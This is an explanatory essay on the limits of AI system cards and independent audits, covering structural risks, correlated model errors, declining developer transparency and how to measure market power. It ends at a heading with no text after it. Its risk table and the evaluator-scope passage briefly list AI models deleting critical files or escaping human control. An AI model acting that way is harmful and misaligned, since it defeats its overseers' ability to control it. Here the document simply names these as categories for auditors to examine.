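Anthropic concedes that a mature field of evaluators does not yet exist. It worries that companies will shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that governments could rate evaluators and assign the best at random. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, criticises OpenAI's rival proposal for letting developers hire their own auditor. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

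The statement also covers a narrow set of risks. The evaluator would assess only biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those worse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* leaves the effects on workers and the economy to a separate policy framework. So Anthropic accepts outside checks on roughly the risks that developers already measure, and its framework does not extend those checks to dependence or market power.

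### The risks auditors would cover

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover more than that. They set out four categories and compare them with the policies of developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the Californian and New York laws, and the EU's Code of Practice.

| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, large-scale disinformation | Partly | Partly | Fully |
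| Unintended system behaviour | A model deleting critical files or escaping human control | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft of model weights or customer data, sabotage of models | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis, encouragement of self-harm | Partly | Not covered | Partly |

Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise when people interact with AI systems but that don't count as misuse or malfunction. Auditors could probably add most to current system cards by examining these harms. A developer may hold years of conversations and complaints, but it has an obvious reason not to search them too closely for signs that its most loyal users are unwell. An auditor with access to those records could search for those signs. However, a developer can meet its duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act without reporting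 on emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues say structural risks are "not a design target" of the proposal. Their examples are the gradual loss of skills as people leave analysis to AI, economic transformation in general, and society's greater vulnerability to power cuts because so much of its economy runs on AI. They chose risks that someone can link directly to what a company did or failed to do. Emotional dependence qualifies because, however many people it affects, each case involves an identifiable system. They do not oppose auditing structural risks, and suggest that transparency requirements on companies might help others address them.

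Harms from a single product can be hard to separate from structural ones, because the same conversations may contribute to both. If a trainee accountant cannot finish a day's work without one particular chatbot, an auditor could trace the harm to that product. The harm is structural if accountants as a profession forget how to check a balance sheet after years of using a dozen products.

Leaving structural risks out is reasonable, because more access to the developer would not be enough to measure them. In the earlier hospital example, an AAL-4 auditor could inspect all the developer's chips and contracts and still be unable to narrow the estimate, because the two software firms hold the missing information. The auditor could usefully confirm that the developer was not hiding a better estimate, but narrowing it would still require asking the hospitals.

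### What 300 incidents can show

To test their four categories, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. They found that the categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did not cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning.

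This is useful evidence that the list doesn't miss a large share of the harms people report. If 1% of logged incidents were structural, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. But the evidence is weaker than that calculation implies, because Brundage and colleagues give an example of each exception without saying how many incidents it removed. The fourth category is also broad enough to include many harms that the other three miss.

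The exception for minor harms is the more serious difficulty, because many minor harms can add up to a structural one. Invented citations in a single book do little damage. If a tenth of new textbooks contained them, students and researchers would have a real problem, but a reviewer checking one book at a time could still dismiss each case as minor.

An incident database also depends on somebody noticing an event, connecting it to an AI system and reporting it. A slow harm may never produce such an event. Suppose doctors read a million scans a year without AI and miss a tumour in 10% of them. After a decade of relying on AI for most of their work, they miss 12% when they read the same number unaided. They now miss 20,000 more tumours a year, but they would have missed the other 100,000 anyway, and nobody could say which of the 120,000 misses were due to lost skill. A database might contain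 a few of them as ordinary medical errors, or none.

A structural harm sometimes ends in an event. If a model went down and hospitals had to cancel operations, the outage would certainly be entered in the database. But the entry would come after the damage, and there would be no record of the years in which those hospitals gave up their other ways of working.

Detecting the loss of skill in the doctors' case would take a long-running study that included the miss rate from before AI, the number of scans, and regular tests of doctors working without help. The database could add an entry once such a study was published, but someone else would already have done the measuring.

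## The case that some risks belong to no single model or company

Some researchers conclude from cases like the missed tumours that, for certain risks, system cards and audits both examine the wrong thing. Both focus on a model or its maker, while the harm depends on how many people use the model, what else they use, and how rivals and institutions respond. Even if an honest developer tested thoroughly and a capable auditor confirmed every result, the public would still not know how large the risk was.

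### Accidents, misuse and structure

By the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk sorted harms into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed also examining how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, which they called a structural perspective. Their example was Europe's railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which, on a prominent but disputed interpretation, helped to cause the war and widen it. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so inspecting the locomotives would not have revealed the risk.

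Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by asking what would happen if one person or company behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, and cutting off one criminal can prevent a misuse. But in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any single party did. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Market power has been part of the idea from the start, since the possible results they list include monopolistic markets as well as displaced workers.

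They also describe the reverse effect, in which competition affects a product's safety. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone it had detected in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A test of the car's vision would have missed the problem, but an auditor inside Uber could have found the disabled brake. Auditors can therefore look for commercial pressure on a developer, but they cannot see the product's effect on everyone else from inside the company.

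Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defines systemic harm more strictly, as harm that comes from the actions of many agents rather than from a single, acute event. The word "systemic" can mislead, because the EU's Code of Practice uses it for dangers such as cyber offence, which one model could enable by itself.

### From the model to the society around it

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a testing scheme with three layers, illustrated with misinformation. At the capability layer, a tester measures how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, the tester finds out whether people believe them, which depends on who the users are and how clearly the product labels its output. The systemic impact layer covers whether public trust in shared sources of information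 falls. That depends on things like the strength of a country's fact-checkers, so the same error rate could do far more damage in one country than in another.

The researchers who proposed this scheme all worked at Google DeepMind, yet they assign only part of the job to developers. They hold AI developers primarily responsible for testing capabilities, but think application makers are best placed to study human interaction and that governments and other third parties are often best placed to study systemic impact.

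*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes two groups of effects. Seven can be studied in a base system, meaning one with no particular use yet: bias, cultural values and sensitive content, uneven performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental impact, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The other five appear only among people and in society: trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and the wider ecosystem and environment. This second group includes overreliance, under trust and autonomy, and growing market concentration, under concentration of authority.

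Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) adopt this division in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and explain how the two sides depend on each other. A tester can find biased associations in a model's output, but needs evidence from society to link them to actual discrimination.

The boldest claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is its title, *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email can be ordinary because the harmful part is the linked page, which the model writing the email isn't given. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails. The example is a little dated, because an AI agent that writes the email and also builds the fake page has access to both. But a fraudster can still split the work between two companies' models.

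The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are writing primarily about misuse, and they allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it makes sense to study models to understand overreliance on bad legal or medical advice. Market power isn't their subject, and it needs a different argument, because a model's owner could overcharge even if the model had all the relevant context.

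An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University distinguishes hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, from the harms people suffer. It warns that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the focus on the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

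The essay applies the same reasoning to sexual images made or shared without consent. Dataset suppliers can filter their collections, model developers can test outputs, payment firms can cut off sites that profit from the images, and search engines can remove results. Groups that work with victims are often best at recognizing the material. On this view, policymakers should first identify everything that contributes to a harm, then assign each task to whoever has the expertise, independence and capacity for it. A developer's own test would be one of those tasks.

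### How a risk escapes a test of one model

The simplest mechanism is aggregation, in which choices that are sensible for each customer make the whole group fragile. Suppose ten hospitals run separate scheduling systems, each of which fails on four days a year. A shared AI system fails on only two, so switching halves each hospital's downtime. If the separate systems failed independently, five or more hospitals would be down on the same day about once in 70,000 years. After all ten switch, they go down together twice a year, and none can take another's patients. The developer could report the system's reliability accurately, but the figure would show the improvement at each hospital and not the new risk of simultaneous failure.

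When many firms use the same algorithm, they can do harm even if it works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse firms that take turns hiring, each choosing the remaining candidate it ranks highest. In their model, an algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than a human adviser, so each firm has reason to adopt it. But firms that use the same ranking also share its mistakes, and their hires can be worse on average than if all of them had relied on the less accurate humans.

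Later theory suggests that this loss is modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures it and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm can even outperform separate ones if it pools their information. These results concern the average quality of hiring decisions, so they don't address the risk to the ten hospitals.

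Combining forecasts from copies of one model adds little information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested this with agents that forecast the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. At that correlation, ten agents provide about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

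Buying from several companies may not solve the problem, because a risk can also come from how different companies' systems interact. Suppose a bank checks its software with models from two companies, and each model misses 10% of security flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of flaws get past both, but if one model misses half of the flaws that the other misses, 5% do. Each company would correctly report a 10% miss rate in both cases.

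Models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so the problem could grow as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of the answers suggest that the outcomes were in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

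Different harms can also interact. Bales describes a scenario in which disinformation, unemployment and the spread of dangerous weapons together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales considers this plausible enough to investigate but does not predict it. If the scenario is right, a developer that tests for each harm separately will underestimate the total damage.

Even a researcher who could read every company's records could not observe the same society without the product. For example, a country might have 10,000 trainee accountants when an AI bookkeeper arrives and 8,000 five years later. If the number would otherwise have held steady, the product eliminated 2,000 trainee jobs. If the profession would have grown to 11,000 trainees, it eliminated 3,000. If firms would have moved so much work abroad that only 7,500 remained, it saved 500. The developer's usage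 logs are equally consistent with all three possibilities.

Weidinger and colleagues note that some harms are hard to trace even in hindsight, such as the link between social media and teenage eating disorders. They also cite Collingridge's dilemma. People who evaluate a technology early, as developers do in a system card, can still change it but have poor information, while later evaluators have good information but less influence.

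A developer can create a comparison by releasing a product in some places before others, and Weidinger and colleagues include staged release among their methods for studying systemic impact. The comparison works only while the places stay separate. If accountants in towns with the AI bookkeeper take clients from towns without it, the comparison towns lose jobs too, and the product looks better for employment than it is. Independent researchers can compare more places and years, but they can't observe the same society without the product either.

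### Traces in one model, and the question of blame

Tests of models can still reveal something about structural risks. Researchers measured shared errors just by putting the same questions to several models, and a developer could do this with its rivals' public models and print the result in its system card. Usage logs also contain some evidence. Weidinger and colleagues say that data on how consumers use an application can put its maker in a key position to evaluate systemic impact, and the model's developer often makes the application too. Solaiman and colleagues connect each of their seven base-system categories to at least one effect on society. The cost of training, which a developer knows exactly, affects how many companies can afford to compete.

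O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, makes the related point that one model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard on that model could reduce all three. Both points are good reasons for developers to act, but they don't show that developers can measure the result, since a company can reduce a risk without knowing its total size.

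Critics also worry that calling a risk "structural" excuses companies too easily. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says the word suggests "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". A dominant supplier could use it that way by pointing out that all ten hospitals chose its product freely. But an investigator might find contracts that penalize hospitals for using a second supplier, or file formats that make it expensive to switch. Those are one company's decisions, and its records contain evidence of them.

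The boundaries are loose enough to make this a real danger. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post that develops Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea, accepts that a separate category of structural risks would have vague edges and would partly overlap with accidents and misuse. But someone can still be at fault for a structural risk, and a developer that can't measure a harm may still owe part of its costs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on factors outside the model, yet they hold that developers morally should bear some of the costs of harmful use because they profit from the beneficial uses.

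### What evidence each side could accept

The disagreement is partly testable. On release day, a developer could publish how often trial users follow wrong advice from its model without checking it. Two years later, an outside body could measure how well regular users of that product and its rivals work without AI. If the release-day figures predicted the loss of skill better than hours of use alone did, people who hold the structural view should accept that a system card can contain useful information about dependence. Developers should concede that their figure did not measure this loss if it varied widely between countries that used the same model in similar amounts.

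*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applies a comparable standard to groups of models. It argues that a useful audit must estimate how the models relate to each other and then check that estimate against actual failures. The paper's measure of how differently models seem to generate their answers predicts shared failures that comparing the answers' meanings does not explain.

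*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores each model separately on the EU Code's four risks, using 19 public benchmarks. The scores depend on the paper's choice of which benchmarks bear on which harms, and a different rule for combining them can change how the models rank. Comparing the rankings with later incidents would show how well they predict harm outside the tests.

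Few such checks exist for society as a whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and Raman, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still lists validation among the open questions. Frequent model releases make validation harder. Anthropic has recently published a system card about every six weeks. At that rate, a two-year study of one model would end some 17 cards later, and most of its subjects would have changed models several times.

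Outages and withdrawals provide a quicker test of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that changing one party's behaviour leaves a structural risk about the same. Suppose a company withdraws its chatbot from a country. If users move to a rival within days and the harm continues at the same level, the risk did not depend on that company. If the harm falls by half and stays there, the company was contributing much of it, and its contracts and design choices are worth examining more closely.

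## What developers leave out of their reports, and why

Developers often leave out of their system cards basic facts about how they made a model, such as how much electricity they used in training or how they treat the people who label their data. A company may omit these facts because nobody has a reliable way to measure them, or because it would rather not publish them. An auditor or a disclosure law can overcome a company's reluctance to publish, but not the lack of a reliable way to measure.

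### Seven subjects in 186 release reports

Reuel and colleagues presented the most detailed count of what developers publish at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gathered the reports that accompanied 186 model releases between 2018 and September 2025 and checked each for the seven subjects that Solaiman and colleagues think a tester can study before a model has any particular use. They also found 248 later sources on the same subjects. Third parties alone produced 211 of these, developers alone produced 17, and in the other 20 a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

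Annotators scored each subject from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or repeat the test. When two annotators scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time. First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting 2.64.

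| Subject | Release reports that mention it | Third-party results, one per model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions in data labelling and moderation | 8% | 0 |

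Third-party evaluations fill some of the gaps, especially on bias, but about half of their results concern sensitive content, which is also the topic developers cover most. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned working conditions, and the search found no third-party evaluations of them.

The difference between 0.77 and 2.64 is partly an effect of the scoring. A release report gets a 0 for any subject it omits, whereas a third-party paper seems to be scored only on the subjects it evaluates, so a study of bias isn't marked down for omitting carbon emissions. Release reports average about 0.56 across all seven subjects, but about 1.7 on the subjects they mention. Reuel and colleagues also found the third-party work by searching for evaluations, and apart from leaderboards they kept only peer-reviewed papers. Reviewers expect a paper to explain its methods, so these papers were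 likely to score high for detail. The remaining gap of about one point still matters, since it is roughly the difference between reporting a result and explaining how it was obtained.

The score depends on how fully a test is reported, not on its quality, so a poor test of bias that its author describes fully can earn a 3, while a careful one can earn a 2 because the developer gives only the result. The count also excludes effects on society, such as overreliance and market concentration, and the biosecurity tests that developers run with bodies like METR. A developer with low scores may therefore still be doing serious work on the short list of severe risks.

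First-party reporting averaged 0.77 overall, including what developers published after release. At release, academic developers also averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits each averaged 0.56, and government developers averaged 0.36. For the overall average to reach 0.77, the later first-party results must average about 2, so developers who return to a subject usually give real results. But those results can come late. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model, when many customers had already chosen it.

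Environmental reporting has declined the most. Release reports scored an average of 2.25 on environmental impact in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average partly recovered to 0.79 in late 2024, and the 2022 figure covers only four models. Comparisons within one company are more convincing because they don't depend on which companies released models that quarter. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one.

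The average score across all seven subjects rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, mainly because developers wrote more about bias, sensitive content and privacy. The rise appears in only one quarter, which had 11 models, and the score for working conditions was still zero. The data end there, so they do not cover the much longer cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

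### What people in the field say about motive

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies and the rest at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. One company employee said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

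Other interviewees blamed the methods. One company evaluator said that most of the seven subjects lacked meaningful tests and that designing new ones was "incredibly time consuming". A non-profit employee mentioned a shortage of research staff. An interviewee pointed out that environmental impact depends partly on where a data centre is, and that some computing providers won't give customers even its zip code.

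The popularity of sensitive content as a subject is consistent with both explanations. A start-up employee said sensitive content was easier to define and measure than the other subjects, at least within one culture. A university researcher said companies concentrate on toxic output because they already count it as a corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance do less damage to their reputation.

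Ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common any of these motives is. The interviewers recruited through their own contacts, and they showed people graphs of reporting trends before asking for an explanation, as their guide required. This may have encouraged people to explain a decline they would not otherwise have noticed. The admissions of reluctance still deserve more weight than the complaints about methods, because an employee has little to gain by saying that companies stay silent to protect their image. It is convenient for a company, however, to believe that nobody knows how to measure what goes unreported.

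### What companies stopped disclosing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies instead of individual reports. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of about May 2025. The average was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

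Companies disclosed little about what happens after release. They scored 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers details such as the main products built on a model, how many users they have and the largest government contracts. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most on usage because it released analyses of a million conversations and of the economic tasks people did with Claude.

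The fall from 58 is not a clean measure of growing secrecy, because the indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the team rewrote, merged or split the others, often to make them stricter. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), tells readers to keep this change in mind. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). When companies refused, the researchers compiled reports from public sources, and these scored about half as much as the ones companies wrote themselves. Scores fell for seven of the nine companies included in both years, but the stricter indicators could explain some of that decline too.

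Better evidence comes from facts that a company published one year and withheld the next. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, put its energy use for training at 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and also gave its carbon emissions. In 2025 it gave neither and referred instead to its computing providers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, although doing so requires no new measurement methods.

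Some companies explained why they left information out. Google said that the industry has no standard methods for reporting environmental impact, that computing figures could reveal trade secrets, and that some downstream impacts are difficult to measure. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators in its report. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the answer for 33 indicators.

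Google's point about environmental methods is hard to accept as a full explanation, because IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, both disclosed the energy and water they used for training. Meta published an emissions estimate of 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for Llama 4. The other ten companies disclosed none of the key environmental figures. A common standard would make the figures easier to compare, but a company can publish an estimate and explain its method without one.

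Developers may be sincerely concerned about trade secrets. IBM, which said its model cost about $10 million to build, probably had less to hide from competitors than a company training one of the largest models. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing for the models that seem to use the most. But a company that keeps a number from the public to protect a trade secret must have that number, and an auditor bound by confidentiality could check it.

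The scores range from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and Stanford HAI takes this as evidence that transparency depends more on how much each company values it than on incentives across the industry. But the high scores may simply reflect customer demand. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product.

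A developer can score well for usage data and still lack important information about how its models are used. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, two of the most open developers in the industry, each earned at least 80% of the points for usage data, yet both disclosed that they lack key information from the businesses that deploy their models. The same difficulty arose with the hospitals and their software suppliers.

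### Do developers worry about the right things?

A developer might answer that it leaves out society-wide effects because they rarely harm anyone. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) could lend some support to this. It covers 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face as of July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the default template. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates.

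They compared these mentions with the MIT Risk Repository, which holds 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model sorted the risks developers mentioned and the incidents into the repository's seven categories.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or failures and limits of the system | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
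| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Judging by recorded harms, critics who say developers worry about the wrong things are at least half mistaken. Developers' two main concerns, bias and technical failure, account for over half of those harms. Privacy, socioeconomic harm and overreliance each make up a larger share of the risks researchers raise than of recorded harms, and together they account for 14% of recorded harms. Without privacy, which is hardly a structural risk, the figure is 6%, or about 52 incidents. Developers rarely mention the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits, which account for 4% of the risks researchers raise.

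The percentages overstate how closely the risks in developers' cards match real incidents, because they compare broad categories. For example, the system failure category includes both an incident in which a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a developer's warning that a language model struggles with texts longer than 128 tokens. The warning would not have led readers to expect the incident. Most of these cards also describe small or adapted models rather than the products of the largest companies, whose lawyers presumably scrutinize what a card admits more closely.

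Slow harms seldom reach the database, so the low figures for social harm have the same weakness as Brundage and colleagues' review of 300 incidents. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the researchers' concerns as forward-looking. Classification errors could also distort the figures. The language model's labels matched those of human coders on 84% of a sample of developers' risks, and a similar error rate among the incidents could easily double or halve a category that holds only 2% of them. The database doesn't weight harms by size either, so a scam with one victim and a failure that affects a million people could each be a single entry.

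The comparison is therefore a fair defence of what developers include, but a poor guide to how much they leave out. It also shows that deliberate misuse of AI, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, makes up 22% of recorded incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers mention. This gap can't be explained by harms being slow to appear, because these harms are quick, visible and already in the news.

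### Telling reluctance from ignorance

A company that stops publishing a figure can rarely justify this by saying it has no method for producing it. AI21 Labs' energy use and OpenAI's computing provider are clear examples. The general decline in environmental reporting is probably another, given what the interviewees said and that other companies still publish estimates. Larger models may run in several rented data centres, which makes the figures harder to compile, but the developer still receives the bills. Some sponsors of drug trials have similarly withheld unwelcome results.

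The difficulty of measuring bias only partly explains why developers leave it out of their reports. The university researcher who said that bias depends heavily on context has a point, and a test that works for one language or country may be useless in another. But Meta once reported such tests in detail, and the employee who spoke of downplaying the subject gave politics as the reason.

Working conditions in data labelling and moderation are harder to classify because most developers never reported them. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of reliable methods, yet their appendix lists three sets of standards, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. IBM also earned the Transparency Index's point for disclosing the pay, location and protections of the workers who generate its data. A developer that uses contractors may not hold the payroll records,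 but it can require them in the contract. Inattention seems a better explanation than difficulty, and two of the interviewees said so.

Limited testing methods more plausibly explain why most reports leave out privacy. A model may have memorised personal details that no tester thinks to ask for, so a clean result shows only that the attempted prompts failed to extract anything. Reuel and colleagues note that established techniques for protecting personal data are hard to adapt to generative models. Developers could still publish the tests they have, and 17% of release reports at least mention privacy.

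A company that runs its own chatbot knows how many people use it and can estimate what they use it for, so if it publishes no usage figures, it is choosing not to. But a developer may know very little about the people who use its model through another company's product, as IBM and Writer admit.

An earlier mention of economic effects or overreliance proves much less. OpenAI discussed both in its 2023 GPT-4 card but had no figures of its own on the economic effects. If later cards discuss them less, readers have lost some useful warnings but no measurements.

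A legal duty to publish would help show whether developers lack a method or are withholding information in the remaining cases. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, about which most companies have said little while copyright lawsuits continue. Wan and colleagues expected the duty to raise scores in later editions of the Index. If companies that disclosed almost nothing about their data produce adequate summaries once the law requires it, they already had a method for doing so.

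## Market power

A developer lacks most of the figures it would need to measure its own market power, so a duty to publish them would help little. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing its customers. It depends on what else those customers could buy and how hard it would be to switch. A developer knows its own prices and sales but not its rivals' sales, contracts or costs.

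### Concentration at different layers

Competition authorities usually begin with market shares, which they summarise with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

Suppose ten companies sell AI applications to lawyers and each has 10% of the market. A lawyer comparing the applications would see plenty of choice, and the concentration index would be 10 × 10², or 1,000, which would raise little concern. If seven of the applications run on model A and three on model B, the index for the models is 70² + 30², or 5,800. If A and B both rent their computing from the same cloud provider, the index for that layer is 10,000.

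The developer of model A could not work out the 5,800 from its own records.

| Figure | Who holds it | What the developer of model A sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of model A | Its developer, and any cloud company that resells it | Its own revenue, with less detail on resold use |
| Sales of model B | B's developer and resellers | Nothing |
| Each application's share of lawyers | The ten application companies, each for itself | A rough guess from how much its seven customers buy |
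| How an application divides its requests between models | That application's maker | Only the requests that reach A |
| Discounts and exclusivity terms | The parties to each contract | Its own contracts |
| Where customers would go after a price rise | Nobody, until someone asks them or prices change | Who leaves, but seldom where they go |

If three of A's seven customers sent half their requests to B without telling A's developer, A's share would be 55% and the index 5,050. A's developer would notice the missing requests but could not tell whether those customers were using B or selling less. The two developers could not simply pool their records, because rivals that exchange prices and customer lists risk breaking competition law.

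Published estimates of AI developers' market shares vary widely with the choice of market. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language-model interfaces at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770. Similarweb, which sells data on web traffic, had less reason to favour any developer. In January 2026 it gave ChatGPT 64.5% of visits to generative AI websites, Google's Gemini 21.5% and Claude about 2%, for an index of about 4,600.

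Neither estimate is a reliable guide to the end of 2026, because Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times its level a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026).

### What customers would do after a price rise

Authorities define a market by asking whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, usually 5% or 10%. If too many customers would switch to products outside it, the market is wider than the authority assumed.

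The profit margin determines how many sales a seller can lose before a 5% price rise becomes unprofitable. Suppose a unit of AI use sells for $100 and costs $15 to supply, so the seller makes $85. After the rise, it makes $90 on each unit it still sells. If it loses a fraction L of its sales, it breaks even when 90 × (1 − L) = 85, so L is about 5.6%. If the original margin were $40, the seller would break even after losing about 11% of its sales.

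The $85 margin is close to Anthropic's. Herrera and Kahn report that the company took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, which leaves about 85%. Assuming no other costs varied with sales, a 5% price rise would lose the company money if more than about one dollar in every 18 of sales went elsewhere. Anthropic could learn something by raising prices for a few customers and counting those who left. But the authority is asking what would happen if every model in the market cost more, which Anthropic can't test.

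The margin alone does not prove market power. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the same six months, and subtracting that reduces the 85% to about 26%. A company that charges nearly seven times its serving cost may be exploiting its customers or recovering the cost of building the model, and Anthropic's accounts are consistent with both.

There is reasonable evidence that customers switch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's 45% revenue growth in the third quarter as disappointing by the company's own standards. He attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models and an impressive rival, OpenAI's Astra. Large buyers can also keep several suppliers. Cheng (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, points out that the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from competing developers, so their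 users could choose another model if Claude became worse or more expensive than its rivals.

A company can still have market power when its customers switch readily to other products. A monopolist that has already raised its price as far as it profitably can will lose customers even to poor substitutes if it raises the price further. Treating this switching as evidence of competition is called the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court cleared the chemical company du Pont partly because buyers moved readily between cellophane and other wrappings. To avoid this mistake, an investigator needs to know what the price would be under competition.

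### Statements a rival could use in court

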